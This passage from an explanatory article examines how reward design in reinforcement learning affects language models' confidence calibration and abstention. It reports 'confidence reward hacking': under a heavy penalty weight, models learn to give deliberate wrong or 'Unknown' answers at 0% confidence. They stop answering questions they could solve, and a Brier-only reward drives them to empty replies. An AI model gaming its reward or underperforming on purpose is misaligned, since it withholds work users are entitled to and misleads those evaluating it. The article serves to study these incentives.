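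RLCR doesn't reduce guessing, though. About 38% of the model's HotpotQA answers were still wrong, almost the same share as under right-or-wrong rewards. The improvement helps only if a person or program uses the stated probability to decide which answers to trust.

### When a deliberate error pays

The balance between the two parts of the reward matters. Suppose the reward is 1 point for a right answer minus λ times the Brier penalty. An honest answer with probability p of being right then earns

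p − λp(1 − p)

on average. A deliberate error reported at 0% confidence has no penalty and earns 0:

| Chance of being right | Honest answer, λ = 1 | Honest answer, λ = 2 | Deliberate error at 0% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.09 | −0.12 | 0 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| 80% | 0.64 | 0.48 | 0 |

When λ is 1, an honest answer never has a lower expected score than a deliberate error, because its expected score is p², which can't be negative. When λ is 2 and p is 30%, the deliberate error has the higher expected score. In general, this happens whenever p is below 1 − 1/λ, which is only possible if λ is above 1.

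Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, call this confidence reward hacking and show that models learn to do it. They trained Qwen2.5 3B on several datasets, including a version of HotpotQA with two paragraphs removed at random from each question. Its accuracy on that version was:

| Questions | Right-or-wrong reward | λ = 1 | λ = 2 |
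|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 62.7% | 63.2% | 53.0% |
| Medium | 42.5% | 41.8% | 23.2% |
| Hard | 21.0% | 20.3% | 9.6% |

With λ = 2, the model lost about a sixth of its right answers on easy questions and more than half on hard ones, as the formula predicts. On DeepMath, a mathematics dataset, its accuracy fell to nearly zero at every level of difficulty. But λ = 2 did almost no harm on BigMath, another mathematics dataset, or on HotpotQA with all the relevant paragraphs.

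Tan and colleagues leave the reason for these differences open, but it may be the model's overall accuracy. Under the right-or-wrong reward, accuracy averaged below 50% across the difficulty levels of the two datasets where λ = 2 did damage, and about two-thirds on the other two. A model that can't tell easy questions from hard ones has to give them all the same confidence. With λ = 2, answering then loses points whenever average accuracy is below 50%. This is close to the condition under which the model gradually stops answering, although four datasets are too few to confirm it.

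Near the end of training, the deliberate errors were often replies of "Unknown" or "Not enough information" with 0% confidence, which the grader marked wrong. Setting λ to 2 had in effect created a hidden abstention option with a threshold of 50%. That might suit some developers, but on DeepMath the model also abstained on questions it could have answered.

The reward strongly affected how often Gemma 4 E2B, a small Google model, abstained. On the hard questions with missing paragraphs, it abstained 42% of the time before training. After training, it abstained 67% of the time with λ at 2, 3% with λ at 1, and 0.3% under the right-or-wrong reward. The grader gave no credit for abstaining in any of these runs, so the drop to 0.3% is further evidence that right-or-wrong training suppresses "I don't know".

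Giving no points for right answers is even worse. When Damani and colleagues trained a model on the Brier score alone, its accuracy fell to zero because it learned to give empty or trivial answers at 0% confidence.

### Answering in training, declining in use

Che and colleagues propose a fix for the drift toward abstaining that builds on the same kind of reward. During training, the model has to answer every question and report its confidence. A separate rule withholds answers whose confidence is below a threshold, but only when people use the model. Because the model can't abstain during training, the factor s × (1 − s) never appears, and easy questions keep giving it a useful signal.

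They recommend giving more than 1 point for a right answer and used 2 in their experiments. With a full Brier penalty, a 2-point reward creates the same incentives as λ = 0.5. The extra point matters on questions the model can't yet answer. Under RLCR's reward, raising the chance of being right from 0 to 10% adds only 0.01 points, which gives the model little incentive to improve. With 2 points for a right answer, the same improvement adds 0.11.

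The penalty rule had made the 1.5B model stop answering questions it mostly knew. In three runs, the repaired training raised coverage of such questions from 47% to between 78% and 81%. Accuracy rose from 43% to 69%. A single 7B run reached 98% coverage and 94% accuracy. But the confidence reports came from a small program that read the model's internal state, so these runs don't show that the model could report its confidence in words. RLCR is better evidence that a model can do this.

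A threshold applied after training is also easier to change. A developer could use 50% for film titles and 90% for medical doses without retraining the model, whereas a model trained with a three-way reward has one threshold built in. But the threshold's reliability depends on how accurate the model's confidence is. With a calibration error around 0.2 on unfamiliar questions, answers that pass a 90% threshold could be right far less often than 90% of the time.

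None of these calibration experiments used a model with more than 8 billion parameters, so they are weaker evidence about the leading models of late 2026 than about the method.

### From a number to a sentence

These rewards score either a recognizable refusal or a numerical confidence score, but people mostly read sentences. To train a model to say "I think" at the right times, developers need a grader that scores such wording correctly. Che and colleagues warn that a grader that gives credit for hedged text makes the confidence score less accurate, and they limit their claims to tasks where a program does the grading.

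A grader that marks down hedges, as GPT-4o did in the tests by Lee and colleagues, would cause the opposite problem. Suppose developers used GPT-4o as the grader with the three-way reward, and a model had a 50% chance of being right. At the acceptance rates from those tests, its average rewards would be:

| Reply | Chance that the grader accepts it | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Plain answer | 55% | 0.11 |
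| Hedged answer | 43% | −0.15 |
| "I don't know" | not applicable | 0 |

When a model has a 50% chance of being right, a hedged answer is the most informative reply but gets the lowest reward. The model would get the highest reward by stating its guess plainly, even though its training rewarded "I don't know".
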